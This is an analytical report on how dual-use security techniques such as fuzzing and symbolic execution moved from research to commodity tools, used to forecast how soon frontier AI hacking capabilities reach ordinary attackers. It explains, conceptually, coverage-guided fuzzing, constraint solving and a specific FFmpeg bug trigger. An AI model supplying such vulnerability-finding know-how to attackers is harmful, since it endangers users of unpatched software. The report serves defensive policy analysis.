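# How fast dual-use security techniques spread from research to commodity tools, and what that says about AI

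## The question and how the time is measured

In computer security, a dual-use technique helps defenders find and fix weaknesses in software and also helps attackers find and exploit them. Researchers invent such techniques, publish them and often release programs that carry them out. Some years later, people who could not have invented a technique, and may not understand it, can run it with a few commands.

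Four dual-use security techniques have histories long enough to date their spread. Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Symbolic execution means running a program on unknowns instead of values, then solving the resulting conditions to find inputs for each path through the code. Automated exploit generation produces a working attack on a program without human work. A penetration-testing framework is a toolkit that packages attacks for the authorised testing of networks. AI models can now find and attack software flaws too, and defenders would like to know how long it will take before ordinary criminals can do what only the best models do today. The history of the four older techniques may help answer this if one measures the time the same way in every case, which is most of the difficulty.

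### Flaws, exploits and fixes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. For example, a program might set aside memory for a 64-character name from a web form but never check the name's length. A visitor who sends 500 characters overwrites whatever is next in memory, and one who chooses those characters well may take over the machine. Official definitions are broader. The US standards institute NIST includes weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls, and *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, includes legitimate features that attackers misuse and user errors, such as leaving a default password unchanged. This report uses the narrower meaning because fuzzing and related techniques look for flaws in code.

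An exploit is a program or input that uses a specific vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

"Zero-day" is a messier term. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, lists three definitions each for zero-day vulnerability, zero-day exploit and zero-day attack. They differ on whether the vendor or the public must be unaware of the vulnerability, and on whether the defining feature is the lack of a fix. Two people can therefore agree that something is a zero-day without noticing that they mean different things. The sense that matters for the spread of techniques is a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's makers do not yet know of it.

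*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) sets these events on a timeline. A programmer introduces the flaw. Attackers find it and start using it. The vendor finds it too, and usually nobody can tell who found it first. Then come public disclosure, antivirus signatures that recognise the exploit, and the patch. The danger ends only when the last affected machine is patched. Open-source software also carries a risk from the patch gap, which is the time between a fix appearing in public source code and reaching users. During that time, anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw.

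Researchers can't publish the defensive half of a technique and keep back the rest, mainly because defense and attack rely on the same technique. A fuzzer, for example, finds inputs that crash a program. The developer studies a crash to repair the code and the attacker studies it to write an exploit, but up to that point both have done the same work with the same tool. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security writer Schneier compares this to medicine, where nobody can teach doctors to treat poisoning without also teaching them how to poison. The same applies to packaged tools. The NCSC counts scanners built for professional penetration testers among the tools that attackers use, since such a scanner looks for publicly known vulnerabilities no matter who runs it.

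After finding a flaw, an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender needs a patch that breaks nothing else and then needs thousands of other people to install it. According to the policy publication Lawfare, frontier AI so far seems much better at speeding up finding flaws than making patches.

Packaging matters because it changes who can attack. In 1998, Schneier recalls, the seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in half an hour. They were partly boasting, but they had real skill, and attacks at the time required it. "Script kiddies", by contrast, knew very little and ran tools that other people had written. As the tools spread, the number of possible attackers grew. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, puts most script kiddies among the "thrill seekers", well below nation-states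 with large teams and secret capabilities. Criminals fall between the two. Some gangs are sizeable and skilled, and a few employ moonlighting state hackers. "Ordinary attackers" therefore means people who depend on tools they did not build, whatever their motive, though the group has no sharp boundary.

### Four milestones

The first milestone is the earliest published demonstration in which researchers use the technique to find or exploit real flaws in real software. Its date is the year of the paper, technical report or conference talk that presents it. A proposal without a running program does not count.

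The second milestone is the first tool that anyone can download or buy without asking the inventors. A release announcement or a dated archive of the code is good evidence of when it became available. The gap between the first two milestones can be zero if researchers publish their program with the paper, or it can be many years. Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, distinguishes a technique, a formal procedure for producing some result, from a tool, an instrument for doing it better. A paper passes on a technique only to readers who can follow the procedure.

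The third milestone is the commodity tool, which is free or cheap, maintained, and usable by a competent non-specialist who does not understand how it works. The NCSC uses "commodity" in nearly this sense, for tools openly available on the internet that are relatively simple to use. This milestone's date is the least precise because tools become easier to use gradually. Beginners' manuals, ready-made installation packages and accounts by users who did not help build the tool all help to date it, but the choice still requires judgement, and two careful people could differ by a year or two.

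The last milestone is the first well-documented use by attackers. An indictment can establish it, as can an investigator's report that names the technique and is based on recovered files or logs. A security company's remark that criminals are probably using a technique is not enough. This milestone may not come last in time, because a capable group can use a technique long before anyone makes it easy to use.

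The time a technique takes to spread depends on which milestones are chosen, as an invented example shows. In 1990 a student publishes a crude method for finding flaws, and few people take it up. In 2006 a research team adds one idea that makes the method practical, and puts a rough program online with the paper. In 2013 a volunteer releases a version that installs in a minute and needs no expertise. In 2014 investigators find that a criminal gang has it. The spread took 24 years if counted from the student's publication to the investigators' discovery, but seven if counted from the research team's paper to the volunteer's release.

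| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor (1990) | Attacker use (2014) | 24 years |
| Decisive variant (2006) | Attacker use (2014) | 8 years |
| Decisive variant (2006) | Commodity tool (2013) | 7 years |
| Commodity tool (2013) | Attacker use (2014) | 1 year |

All four figures are correct. Someone arguing that society has decades to adapt will quote the first, and someone trying to alarm a minister will quote the last. The 8-year figure looks like the right one for a defender who has just watched an impressive demonstration, but 2006 can be identified as the decisive year only in hindsight. A person watching a new demonstration cannot easily tell whether it corresponds to 1990 or to 2006, a difference of sixteen years in this example.

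The same problem arises in software generally. Pfleeger describes a 1985 study in which Redwine and Riddle traced software technologies of the 1960s and 1970s, such as Unix and structured programming, through six phases from basic research to popularisation. From the formulation of a concept to the point where popularisation could begin took 11 years in the best case, 23 in the worst and 17 on average. Once developers had built a technology, it took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available. The same cases therefore give an average of 17 years or 7.5, depending on which interval is measured. Pfleeger makes two criticisms of the study that apply equally to attack tools. Redwine and Riddle grouped standards, products and broad ideas together as "technology", and they measured popularity as a share (40%, then 70%) of all software developers, although many technologies suit only some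 of them. A flaw-finding tool can matter a great deal even if 99% of programmers have never used it, which is a good reason to date a commodity tool by when it became available and easy to use rather than by its market share.

### Three distortions

Even with the milestones fixed, the record misleads in three ways.

People remember the techniques that succeeded, so a history built from famous security tools makes spread look faster and more certain than it was for the average promising idea. Averaging the lags of those tools leaves out every method that worked in a paper and went no further. The University of Pennsylvania's *Critiques* lists this among the faults of research on how innovations spread, under the name "pro-innovation bias", the assumption that everyone in the target group will adopt an innovation and nobody will reject it. In Pfleeger's software example, organisations in the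 1990s bought their developers CASE tools, programs meant to support software engineering, and some of those products had left the market by the time she wrote.

Attackers do not publish, so the recorded date of their first use is the date on which somebody caught them and wrote about it. Bilge and Dumitraș measured the delay between first use and public disclosure for individual flaws. They had data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software, including a history, starting in February 2008, of the program files that consenting customers had downloaded. They began with vulnerabilities that were already public, identified the malicious files that exploited each one, and searched the history for the first appearance of those files. If a file had appeared before its vulnerability became public, they counted it as evidence of a zero-day attack. They found 18 such vulnerabilities,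 11 of which had not previously been linked to any zero-day attack. The attacks had run for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. Dumitraș gives a median of 8 months and calls the numbers lower bounds, because an attack may well have begun before its first copy reached a monitored machine. The method also missed, on average, eight zero-days a year that Symantec's analysts already knew about. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-days, calls the rate at which zero-day use goes undetected a key "unknown parameter" in security.

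Detection probably takes even longer for techniques than for exploits. An exploit has to reach the victim's computer, where it may leave a file that someone can find three years later, but a fuzzer runs on the attacker's own computer. The victim sees only the resulting exploit, which looks much the same whether a machine or a person found the flaw. Penetration-testing frameworks are easier to date because parts of them have to run inside the victim's network. Hidden use makes recorded lags too long, while remembering mainly the successes makes them too short, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

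The third distortion concerns techniques that have not yet reached commodity tools. If researchers demonstrated a method in 2010 and no commodity tool exists in late 2026, the lag is at least 16 years. Statisticians call this right censoring. Technion's *Censoring in Statistical Sampling* (2018) illustrates it with a test of a batch of switches. Fifteen had failed, and the analyst knew only that the others had survived more than 4,050 cycles. Leaving out the survivors would make the switches look far less durable than they are.

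The same arithmetic applies to techniques. Suppose three of five techniques got commodity tools after 6, 8 and 10 years, while the other two have gone 15 and 20 years without one. The average for the first three is 8 years. Counting the other two at their minimum raises it to 11.8, and the true average can only be higher. The median is safer because it stays at 10 years whatever happens to the last two, which have both already passed that point. Unlike a switch, which eventually wears out, a technique may never get a commodity tool, and then the group as a whole has no average lag.

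Censoring matters most for the newest capabilities. If an AI model first did something alarming five months ago and no criminal has yet been caught doing the same, the lag is at least five months, which is consistent with a forecast of twelve months.

### One flaw or many

A technique is a way of finding many flaws, while an exploit makes use of one. The two spread at very different speeds. The NCSC notes that attack tools made for a specific purpose usually become commodities once somebody discovers their use, sometimes within a few days. An exploit spreads easily because copying it takes no more skill than copying any other file, but it becomes less useful as more machines install the patch. A flaw-finding technique spreads more slowly because people have to learn it, or somebody has to do the long work of building it into a usable tool. It stays useful after a flaw is patched because its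 users can look for others.

A case in which criminals adopted an exploit over a weekend is therefore almost no help in predicting how soon they will adopt a new method of discovery. People cite the two kinds of case together, which produces figures that range from days to decades and can't be compared.

AI doesn't fit neatly into this division. A capable model finds many flaws, as a technique does, but an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, is also a finished file. Schneier expects people to share such models as script kiddies once shared their tools. If he is right, turning a method into something a non-specialist can run, which was the slow step in the older histories, may take much less time with AI.

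### The forecast and what depends on it

This report tests the forecast that the cyberattack capabilities of the best closed AI models, which are available only through their developers' services, will reach ordinary attackers within 12 to 24 months of first appearing. CyberScoop reported in June 2026 that the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expect advanced hacking capability to be broadly available even sooner, within the year.

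Estimates of lag in AI also need a stated start and end point. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones by comparing the release dates of models with similar test scores. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns against reading more into that figure. The lag between releases is separate from the time a given group needs to get an adequate substitute, and from the time until an actual attack or defence arrives. A short lag between releases does not guarantee that an attack or defence will soon follow.

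Defenders care about the length of this interval because it is the time they have to prepare. The policy researcher Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls it an "adaptation buffer". She argues that training the best model of the day gets steadily more expensive, but once a given level of performance exists, the cost of matching it drops quickly. Performance that first required a world-class computing cluster often requires only a high-end laptop within a couple of years. Keeping a fixed capability away from attackers for good is therefore unrealistic, but governments and companies can use the interval, and perhaps lengthen it a little by delaying open release or spotting dangerous capabilities earlier.

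Whether 12 months is long enough depends on who has to act. A large software company can find and fix many flaws and ship the fixes within a year. Its customers are slower to install them, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that many systems stay unpatched for months or years. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) suggests that the organisations slowest to upgrade have the most to lose. Until now many of them were safe because robbing them was not worth an attacker's time. Cheap automated attacks would remove that protection, even if no attacker specifically targeted them. Having 24 months instead of 12 may give such an organisation a second budget round.

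Unauthorised access can also shorten the buffer. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected partners to give defenders a head start, but Just Security reports that at least one group got unauthorised access through a vendor. Toner also raises the possibility that someone will discover a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The buffer for that new capability would then be close to zero, because attackers would already have the model.

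## Fuzzing, from a 1988 class project to a standard tool

In the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave his graduate operating systems class a list of projects. The first was to feed random characters to Unix programs and see which ones broke. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* still offers the list for download.

The idea for fuzzing came during a storm, when one of the researchers had dialled in to his workstation from home. The wet phone line added stray characters to what he typed, and some of them crashed ordinary Unix programs. The noise was no surprise, but he didn't expect it to crash programs, since a sound program should respond to invalid input with an error message.

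### Blind fuzzing

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, reproduced the effect of the storm with a small program, fuzz, that prints a stream of random characters. They wrote a second program that passes the stream to interactive programs such as text editors as if someone were typing it. Scripts ran each utility on streams of up to 100,000 characters and checked for the file that Unix leaves after a crash. The study counted a crash or a hang as a failure, but not nonsensical output. This is blind fuzzing, in which the tool has no information about the program under test and keeps nothing from earlier runs.

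The three researchers tested 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix, though they tried only one program on one of the versions. On the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed, including vi and emacs, then the most popular editors. Most of the failures had elementary causes, such as writing past the end of an array. The file-transfer and remote-login programs crashed because they read input with gets(), a standard function that cannot limit the length of a line. The Internet worm of 1988 had used the same function to break into machines. The work was therefore connected to security from the start, but the researchers were mainly interested in reliability. When an anonymous referee suggested using random testing to look for security holes, the researchers listed the idea fourth among their future work.

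Programmers had tried something similar before. According to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), they knew from experience in the 1950s, when programs were entered on punch cards, that random input exposed faults. Douglas McIlroy, who worked on Unix at Bell Labs, recalled in a message quoted by McVoy (2022) that Dennis Ritchie once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the main Unix directory, and many crashed. "Nobody was surprised; and nobody was moved to fix the offenders," McIlroy wrote. Neither the 1950s practice nor Ritchie's test led to a published result, so the first milestone for fuzzing is 1989, when the Wisconsin group published its findings in a technical report. The journal version followed in December 1990.

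The second milestone has the same date, or nearly the same, because the researchers offered their tools to anyone who wanted them. The third arguably does too, since the fuzz program was free and people could run it by typing one line, without understanding how it worked. But fuzzing was still not in use everywhere by 1992, so ease of use alone does not decide how fast a technique spreads.

### What vendors did with it

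Five years later a larger Wisconsin group ran the tests again. In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) found that the three systems they could compare had improved: failures fell from 29% to 23% on Sun's version of Unix, from 33% to 18% on Hewlett-Packard's and from 24% to 20% on IBM's. But many of the bugs they had reported in 1990 remained, even though the companies could have downloaded the tool and run it themselves. Across seven commercial systems the failure rate averaged 23%, and the worst was 43%. The rate was 9% for Linux, which volunteers wrote, and 6% for the free GNU utilities. Miller and colleagues thought one reason for the difference might be that a bug report on a GNU program reached a named person who cared about it, while a large company's customers wrote to an anonymous address and might wait a year for a repair.

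Users weren't pressing for fixes either, and worked around crashes instead. In an informal survey for the first study, all but one respondent said they had found bugs they never reported, and about two-thirds of those bugs were serious.

Fuzzing with random data also had a technical limit. The 1995 group could not crash a single network service this way, and these are the programs an intruder would most like to break, because a stranger can reach them from outside. A network service expects messages in a strict format, so it probably discards random bytes before they reach any code with a significant bug.

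The next generation of fuzzers overcame this by using knowledge of the input format. PROTOS, a project at the University of Oulu in Finland, built test messages from a protocol's written description and planted anomalies in them, such as a length field that did not match the data. In February 2002 CERT/CC issued an advisory about flaws that the project's tests had exposed in many vendors' versions of SNMP, the protocol administrators use to manage routers and other network equipment. That year Dave Aitel presented SPIKE, a free kit for building fuzzers of this kind. Users described a message as a series of blocks, and SPIKE filled the blocks with values likely to trigger bugs while keeping the length fields consistent.

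These tools found bugs that blind fuzzing missed, but somebody had to study and describe each protocol first, so the users were mostly specialists and companies that could employ specialists. The *Fuzzing Handbook* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source industry body, dates Microsoft's adoption of fuzzing as a recommended practice to 2004 and the large rise in general use to the early 2010s.

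### Coverage-guided fuzzing

The decisive improvement was to track which parts of the program each input reaches and build new inputs from those that reach new parts. The fuzzer repeats this process and needs no description of the input format.

1. Instrument the program. During compilation, the tool inserts a few extra instructions at each branch in the code, so that every run leaves a record of the branches it took.
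2. Choose a seed from a collection of inputs. At the start this may be one small valid file.
3. Vary the seed by flipping bits, replacing bytes, deleting or repeating a stretch, or splicing it with another seed.
4. Run the program on the result, with a time limit, and set aside any input that makes it crash or hang.
5. Compare the record with those of all earlier runs. If the input reached a new branch, add it to the collection. Otherwise discard it, and go back to step 2.

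An example shows how much time this can save. Suppose a program crashes only if its input begins with the four bytes QUIZ. A byte has 256 possible values, so four bytes have 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. A blind fuzzer that draws all four bytes at random each time needs that many attempts on average, which takes about 50 days at a thousand runs a second.

Now suppose the program checks the letters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. The guided fuzzer starts from AAAA and varies the first byte. After 256 attempts on average, it tries Q, and the program runs its second check, which is code no earlier input had reached. The fuzzer therefore keeps QAAA and varies the second byte. Finding all four letters takes an average of 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts, or about one second.

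The figure of 1,024 rests on three generous assumptions. The first is that the fuzzer always varies the right byte. If the word opens a file of 1,000 bytes and the fuzzer picks one byte at random each time, the search takes about a million attempts, which is still about 4,000 times fewer than guessing the whole word blindly. The second is that the program has no other new branches for the fuzzer to explore. The third and most important is that the program checks each letter separately. Many programs compare all four bytes in a single instruction, so the fuzzer can't tell a half-right guess from a wrong one and again needs 4.3 billion attempts. Some later fuzzers split such comparisons into single bytes, and others hand them to a constraint solver, software that works out which values satisfy a condition.

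### Six years from Bunny to AFL

Several people had the idea at about the same time. Michał Zalewski, a security engineer who later worked at Google, describes their work in AFL++'s *Historical Notes*. In 2007 Tavis Ormandy measured which blocks of code each file in a large collection reached, fuzzed from the best files, and found a good number of vulnerabilities. Jared DeMott presented a coverage-driven fuzzer at the Defcon hacker conference that year. His fuzzer tried to breed one input that covered as much of the program as possible. The loop above works better because it keeps every input that does something new. Zalewski released Bunny the Fuzzer, whose algorithm he describes as not much different from the one that later made him famous.

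Besides following coverage, Bunny was designed to work out how individual bits of the input affected the program's internal state. This made it complicated and fragile, and it needed a tweak or two for nearly every new target. It found few bugs that cruder tools missed, and Zalewski gave up on it.

Zalewski released the first public version of the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) on 12 November 2013, according to its changelog. The *Historical Notes* explain what he did differently. He designed AFL to run programs at close to their normal speed, because a method that is ten times likelier to find a bug per run but a hundred times slower finds fewer bugs in the same time. He also designed it to work on real software without breaking and to spare users the dozens of settings that only a fuzzer's author understands. AFL had three settings, including the name of the output folder, and its error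 messages suggested probable causes when something went wrong. In AFL++'s *Technical Details*, Zalewski calls the tool a "collection of hacks" that he had tested in practice, with no single theory behind it.

Few security tools can be compared as closely as Bunny and AFL, which had the same author and similar algorithms and were both free to download. Bunny disappeared, while AFL became the base for most later research. *Registered Report* (2022) dissected AFL, and its first explanation for the tool's success was that researchers could run it on many programs out of the box. The comparison isn't perfect, because computers were faster in 2013 than in 2007 and better crash detectors had arrived in between, but the underlying idea is unlikely to explain why only AFL caught on.

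AFL's home page lists bugs in well over a hundred programs, including Firefox, Internet Explorer, Safari, Adobe Reader, OpenSSL and the iOS kernel. Zalewski wasn't running the fuzzer at scale himself, and he credits much of the list to other users. This is good evidence that AFL had reached the third milestone, the commodity tool. The date could be late 2013 or some time in 2014, because the early versions were rough and the changelog shows many fixes and clearer messages.

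Development of the original AFL stopped in November 2017. Because the code was open, Marc Heuse and Heiko Eissfeldt were able to take over maintenance under the name AFL++, according to the project's README, *american fuzzy lop plus plus*. Zalewski's page now directs visitors to AFL++.

### From a tool to a service

A fuzzer detects only errors that make a program crash or hang, and many dangerous errors do neither. For example, a program that reads two bytes past the end of a block of memory usually gets meaningless data and keeps running. AddressSanitizer, built by Google engineers, turns these errors into crashes. It surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones, checks every memory access, and stops the program at the first access that falls in one of those zones. Valgrind, an older tool, could catch many of the same errors but ran too slowly for fuzzing. Arya (2022), in *The Evolution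 of Fuzzing in Finding the Unknowns*, says this family of detectors rose at Google in 2012 and 2013 and puts the slowdown at about 1.5 times.

Google had been fuzzing on spare machines in its data centres since 2009 or 2010, and by 2012 it had a system, ClusterFuzz, that built programs, fuzzed them, sorted the crashes and checked the fixes. Another coverage-guided fuzzer, libFuzzer, followed in 2014 and 2015. It was aimed at developers, who write a fuzz target, a short function that passes the fuzzer's bytes to one part of the program. The example on Arya's slides, for a library that reads XML files, is about ten lines long. Because libFuzzer calls the fuzz target directly, it doesn't have to restart the whole program for every input.

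Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that protected most encrypted websites. It made OpenSSL send chunks of its memory to anyone who sent a message with a false length, an over-read of the kind AddressSanitizer is designed to catch. The flaw embarrassed the large companies that relied on OpenSSL and had contributed little to it, and the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for work on neglected software. Heartbleed helps explain the funding that followed, though it can't explain AFL, which was already five months old. When Google launched OSS-Fuzz on 1 December 2016, it presented the service as the product of several years' work with that initiative.

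OSS-Fuzz continuously fuzzes open-source projects for free. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) describes an early case in FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices. Within hours of a code change, the fuzzer found that the new version read two bytes past the end of a block of memory. The service notified the maintainer, he fixed the bug, and the service confirmed the fix, all in one day.

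The counts in the table come from that announcement; *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017); a Google post (2018); *Taking the next step* (Google, 2023); and the project page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. The first three rows count bugs found or reported, and the last two count bugs fixed.

| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | "several" | 150 | not given |
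| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 | 264 (potential) |
| November 2018 | not given | over 9,000 | not given |
| February 2023 | 850 | 28,000 | over 8,800 |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | 50,000 | over 13,000 |

The May 2025 totals are the latest Google has published, though *Raise or Check?* (2026) counts 1,320 projects in August 2025. The service's first 28,000 fixes took a little over six years, and the next 22,000 took 27 months.

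### Why twenty years, and then three

AFL appeared 24 years after the Wisconsin technical report and six years after the first coverage-guided fuzzers of 2007. A free service that did most of the fuzzing work for the developer followed three years later.

Blind fuzzing was easy to use from the start but found mainly shallow bugs, and the people who could have fixed them had little reason to hurry. PROTOS and SPIKE found deeper bugs but needed expert labour for every protocol. The guided fuzzers of 2007 removed most of that labour in principle, but they were fragile, so some of it was still needed. Of these tools, only AFL found deep bugs with little effort.

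Cheap computing helped, but it would not have been enough without guided fuzzing. At its launch OSS-Fuzz ran about 4 trillion test cases a week, or 6.6 million a second. At that speed, blind guessing would find the four-byte word in 11 minutes but would take about 88,000 years to find an eight-byte word. A guided fuzzer would find the eight-byte word in some 2,000 attempts, on the same generous assumptions as before. Still, unguided fuzzing at large scale compared better with more sophisticated methods than academics liked to admit. Zalewski points to two colleagues who used "dumb" fuzzing to find enough bugs in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video, for a thousand fixes. He doubted that the sophisticated methods then in fashion, mostly based on symbolic execution, could easily match that.

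The effects of the other causes are hard to separate because AddressSanitizer, AFL, Heartbleed, libFuzzer and OSS-Fuzz all appeared within about five years. Each also made the others more useful. For example, a crash detector catches more when paired with a fuzzer that reaches deep code, and fuzzers are more useful when someone pays for the machines. Arya credits automation and ease of use for developers fixing 90% of reported bugs. Money also played a part, and by early 2023 Google had paid more than $600,000 to over 65 people for connecting projects to OSS-Fuzz.

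Writing fuzz targets remained a slow, manual step. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) cites an industry report in which developers needed training to write them, and *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) notes that projects joining OSS-Fuzz must still supply their own. Fuzzing cannot test code that no target reaches, however many machines are running. Google has used language models to write targets. This extended coverage by more than 370,000 lines in 272 projects, SC Media reports, and found 26 bugs that Google said it could not have found otherwise. OSS-Fuzz had been testing OpenSSL for years, but one of the 26 bugs had been in that library for two decades, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*.

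### What attackers did with fuzzers

No well-known indictment or forensic report shows a criminal group using a fuzzer to find the flaws it exploited, so the fourth milestone has no date. Attackers may still have used fuzzers, because victims never see the fuzzing itself. The record would look much the same if every serious exploit writer had been running AFL since 2014.

There is strong circumstantial evidence that attackers used fuzzers too. The tools were free, and they found bugs in the programs attackers most want to break into, such as browsers, document readers and phone software. According to AFL's home page, the tool is probably responsible for quite a few finds that nobody publicly attributed to it. Developers found some of those bugs and fixed them without saying so, but attackers may have found others and kept them secret so that they would stay unfixed.

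To turn a crash into an attack, however, somebody has to work out whether the error gives control over the machine, then write an exploit that gets past the system's defences. For most of this period that took rare skill, so a free fuzzer helped a capable exploit writer much more than it helped a script kiddie. By the standard of section one, fuzzing became a commodity tool for finding flaws without making attacks a commodity.

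Defenders' fuzzing can also help attackers directly. OSS-Fuzz keeps a bug report private for 90 days or until the project fixes the bug, then publishes it with a small file that triggers the crash. Anyone can then use that file against software the developers haven't fixed, or against users who haven't installed the fix. The deadline is meant to push developers to act, and the 90% fix rate suggests that it mostly works. Some fixes are still slow. In a study of 2,269 bugs found by syzbot, an automated fuzzer for operating-system kernels, half of the Linux fixes took longer than 38 days.

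### Did fuzzing come to favour defenders?

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (April 2026) compare language models to fuzzers in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They recall that when fuzzers were first used at large scale, people worried that attackers would find vulnerabilities faster, and attackers did. They argue that fuzzers are now a critical part of defence and that powerful language models will "eventually" become one too, after a transition that may be rough. Anthropic sells such models, so it has an interest in predicting a good outcome, but the argument deserves to be checked on its merits.

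The claim that attackers benefited first has weak support. Carlini and colleagues give no case or figure for attackers' early gains, and there is none in the public record. Attackers did have an opportunity. From 1990 onwards anyone could run the Wisconsin tools, and vendors left many known bugs unfixed for at least five years, so an attacker who tried would have found plenty. But defenders ran the early large-scale fuzzing that can be dated, at Microsoft from 2004 and at Google from about 2009. It is plausible that attackers led at first, and likely that some did, since one person with one computer needs only one good flaw, but this is still a guess.

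The evidence for the second half is much better. OSS-Fuzz has helped to fix 13,000 vulnerabilities, which attackers can no longer use on an up-to-date system. That total doesn't show how many of them attackers would have found, or whether fewer vulnerabilities now remain, so a single project followed over time is more informative. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, gives such an account in *5 years on OSS-Fuzz* (2022). Google began fuzzing curl in July 2017. The project registered six vulnerabilities in 2017 and 2018 with at least partial credit to OSS-Fuzz, and it fixed at least 36 lesser bugs over the five years. The reports later nearly stopped, and by 2022 the few that still came in concerned code that curl had not yet released.

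That last detail explains the defenders' advantage. An attacker can fuzz only the code he can get, and a bug fixed before release never reaches users. Developers can test every change within hours, with targets written by people who know the code. The security engineer Gaynor points out in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* that fixing the shallow bugs lets the fuzzer go deeper, because it no longer keeps hitting the same crashes. He thinks anyone who wants to fuzz an open-source library will get better results by bringing it into OSS-Fuzz than by working alone. An attacker can download the repaired code and fuzz it too, but the defenders will already have done so.

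The advantage doesn't extend to all software. OSS-Fuzz accepts open-source projects with many users or a critical role, which leaves out small projects, and makers of closed software have to arrange their own fuzzing. Even the oldest and simplest method still finds bugs. In 2020, Miller, Zhang and Heymann's *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* applied the original technique to current systems and made 9 of 74 utilities crash or hang on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS. The Linux failure rate was 12%, up from 9% in 1995. These are mostly minor programs that no attacker would bother with, but their bugs remained even though the tool that finds them had been free for thirty years.

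Even heavily fuzzed code still has vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found one in FFmpeg that every fuzzer had missed since 2010. It is triggered when a single video frame contains 65,536 separate slices, which makes a counter collide with a reserved value. Code coverage gives a fuzzer almost no guidance toward such a bug, because a frame with 5,000 slices runs the same code as one with 4,000. The researchers also ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection, and it took complete control of the program's execution on ten fully patched targets. Years of fuzzing had removed the bugs that fuzzers are good at finding, but left others that a tool with different strengths could find.

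The record supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's. Fuzzing has come to favour the defenders of widely used open-source software, as long as somebody pays for the machines and maintainers fix the bugs. Free fuzzers weren't enough on their own. They existed for a quarter of a century before anyone built a service that tested this shared code every day, and building it took a scandal and a very rich company. If "eventually" for AI means as long as fuzzing took, defenders will be ahead in about three years, counting from AFL to OSS-Fuzz, or in 27, counting from the first Wisconsin report.

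## Symbolic execution, which stayed with specialists

A fuzzer finds inputs by trial and error, so even a coverage-guided one gets stuck when a program compares four bytes in a single instruction. Symbolic execution works out the four bytes from the program's code and needs one attempt. Far fewer people use it than fuzzing, although the idea is older, free tools for it have existed for more than 15 years, and even its critics agree that it is more powerful in principle.

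### Solving for an input

Cadar and Sen, in *Symbolic Execution for Software Testing*, explain the method with a program that reads two whole numbers, x and y, and has two branches:

```
if x == 2*y:
    if x > y + 10:
        crash
```

1. Replace the inputs by unknowns. The tool runs the program, but x and y now stand for any numbers at all.
2. Collect the condition on each path. Both outcomes of the first branch are possible, so the tool follows both and notes what must be true on each. If x ≠ 2y, the program ends. If x = 2y, the tool reaches the second branch and splits again. This gives three paths, and the one that crashes has the conditions x = 2y and x > y + 10.
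3. Hand the conditions to a constraint solver. Putting 2y in place of x turns the second condition into 2y > y + 10, so y must be greater than 10.
4. Read off an input. The solver might return x = 30 and y = 15, and the program crashes when someone runs it on those numbers.

If no values satisfy a path's conditions, no input can take that path and the tool drops it.

Symbolic execution produces inputs that trigger the flaws it finds, which makes it as dual-use as fuzzing. Wallace's course slides, *Symbolic Execution* (2010), list "generates concrete attacks" among the method's advantages.

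Symbolic execution can also show that a program doesn't contain a particular flaw, which fuzzing can't. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, give the example of checking that a program has no backdoor past its login. Random tests could run for years without hitting the one input that opens the backdoor. A symbolic execution tool can rule it out by following every path through the program, but only if the program is small enough.

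### Path explosion

Most programs have too many paths to explore in full. The example above has only three because its second branch sits inside the first. When branches are independent, each one doubles the number of paths, so n branches give up to 2ⁿ. Thirty branches can give about a billion paths, which would take 12 days to explore at a thousand paths a second. Forty can give about a trillion, which would take 35 years. A large application has many thousands of branches, and a loop that runs until the user enters a certain value has no limit on its number of paths.

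Even a very short program can defeat symbolic execution. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) describes one that reads 100 characters and fails if exactly 25 of them are the letter B. Each character is either a B or something else, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ paths, a 31-digit number. A coverage-guided fuzzer handles this program much better because it can track how often the check for a B succeeds and keep the inputs with more Bs, wherever they appear.

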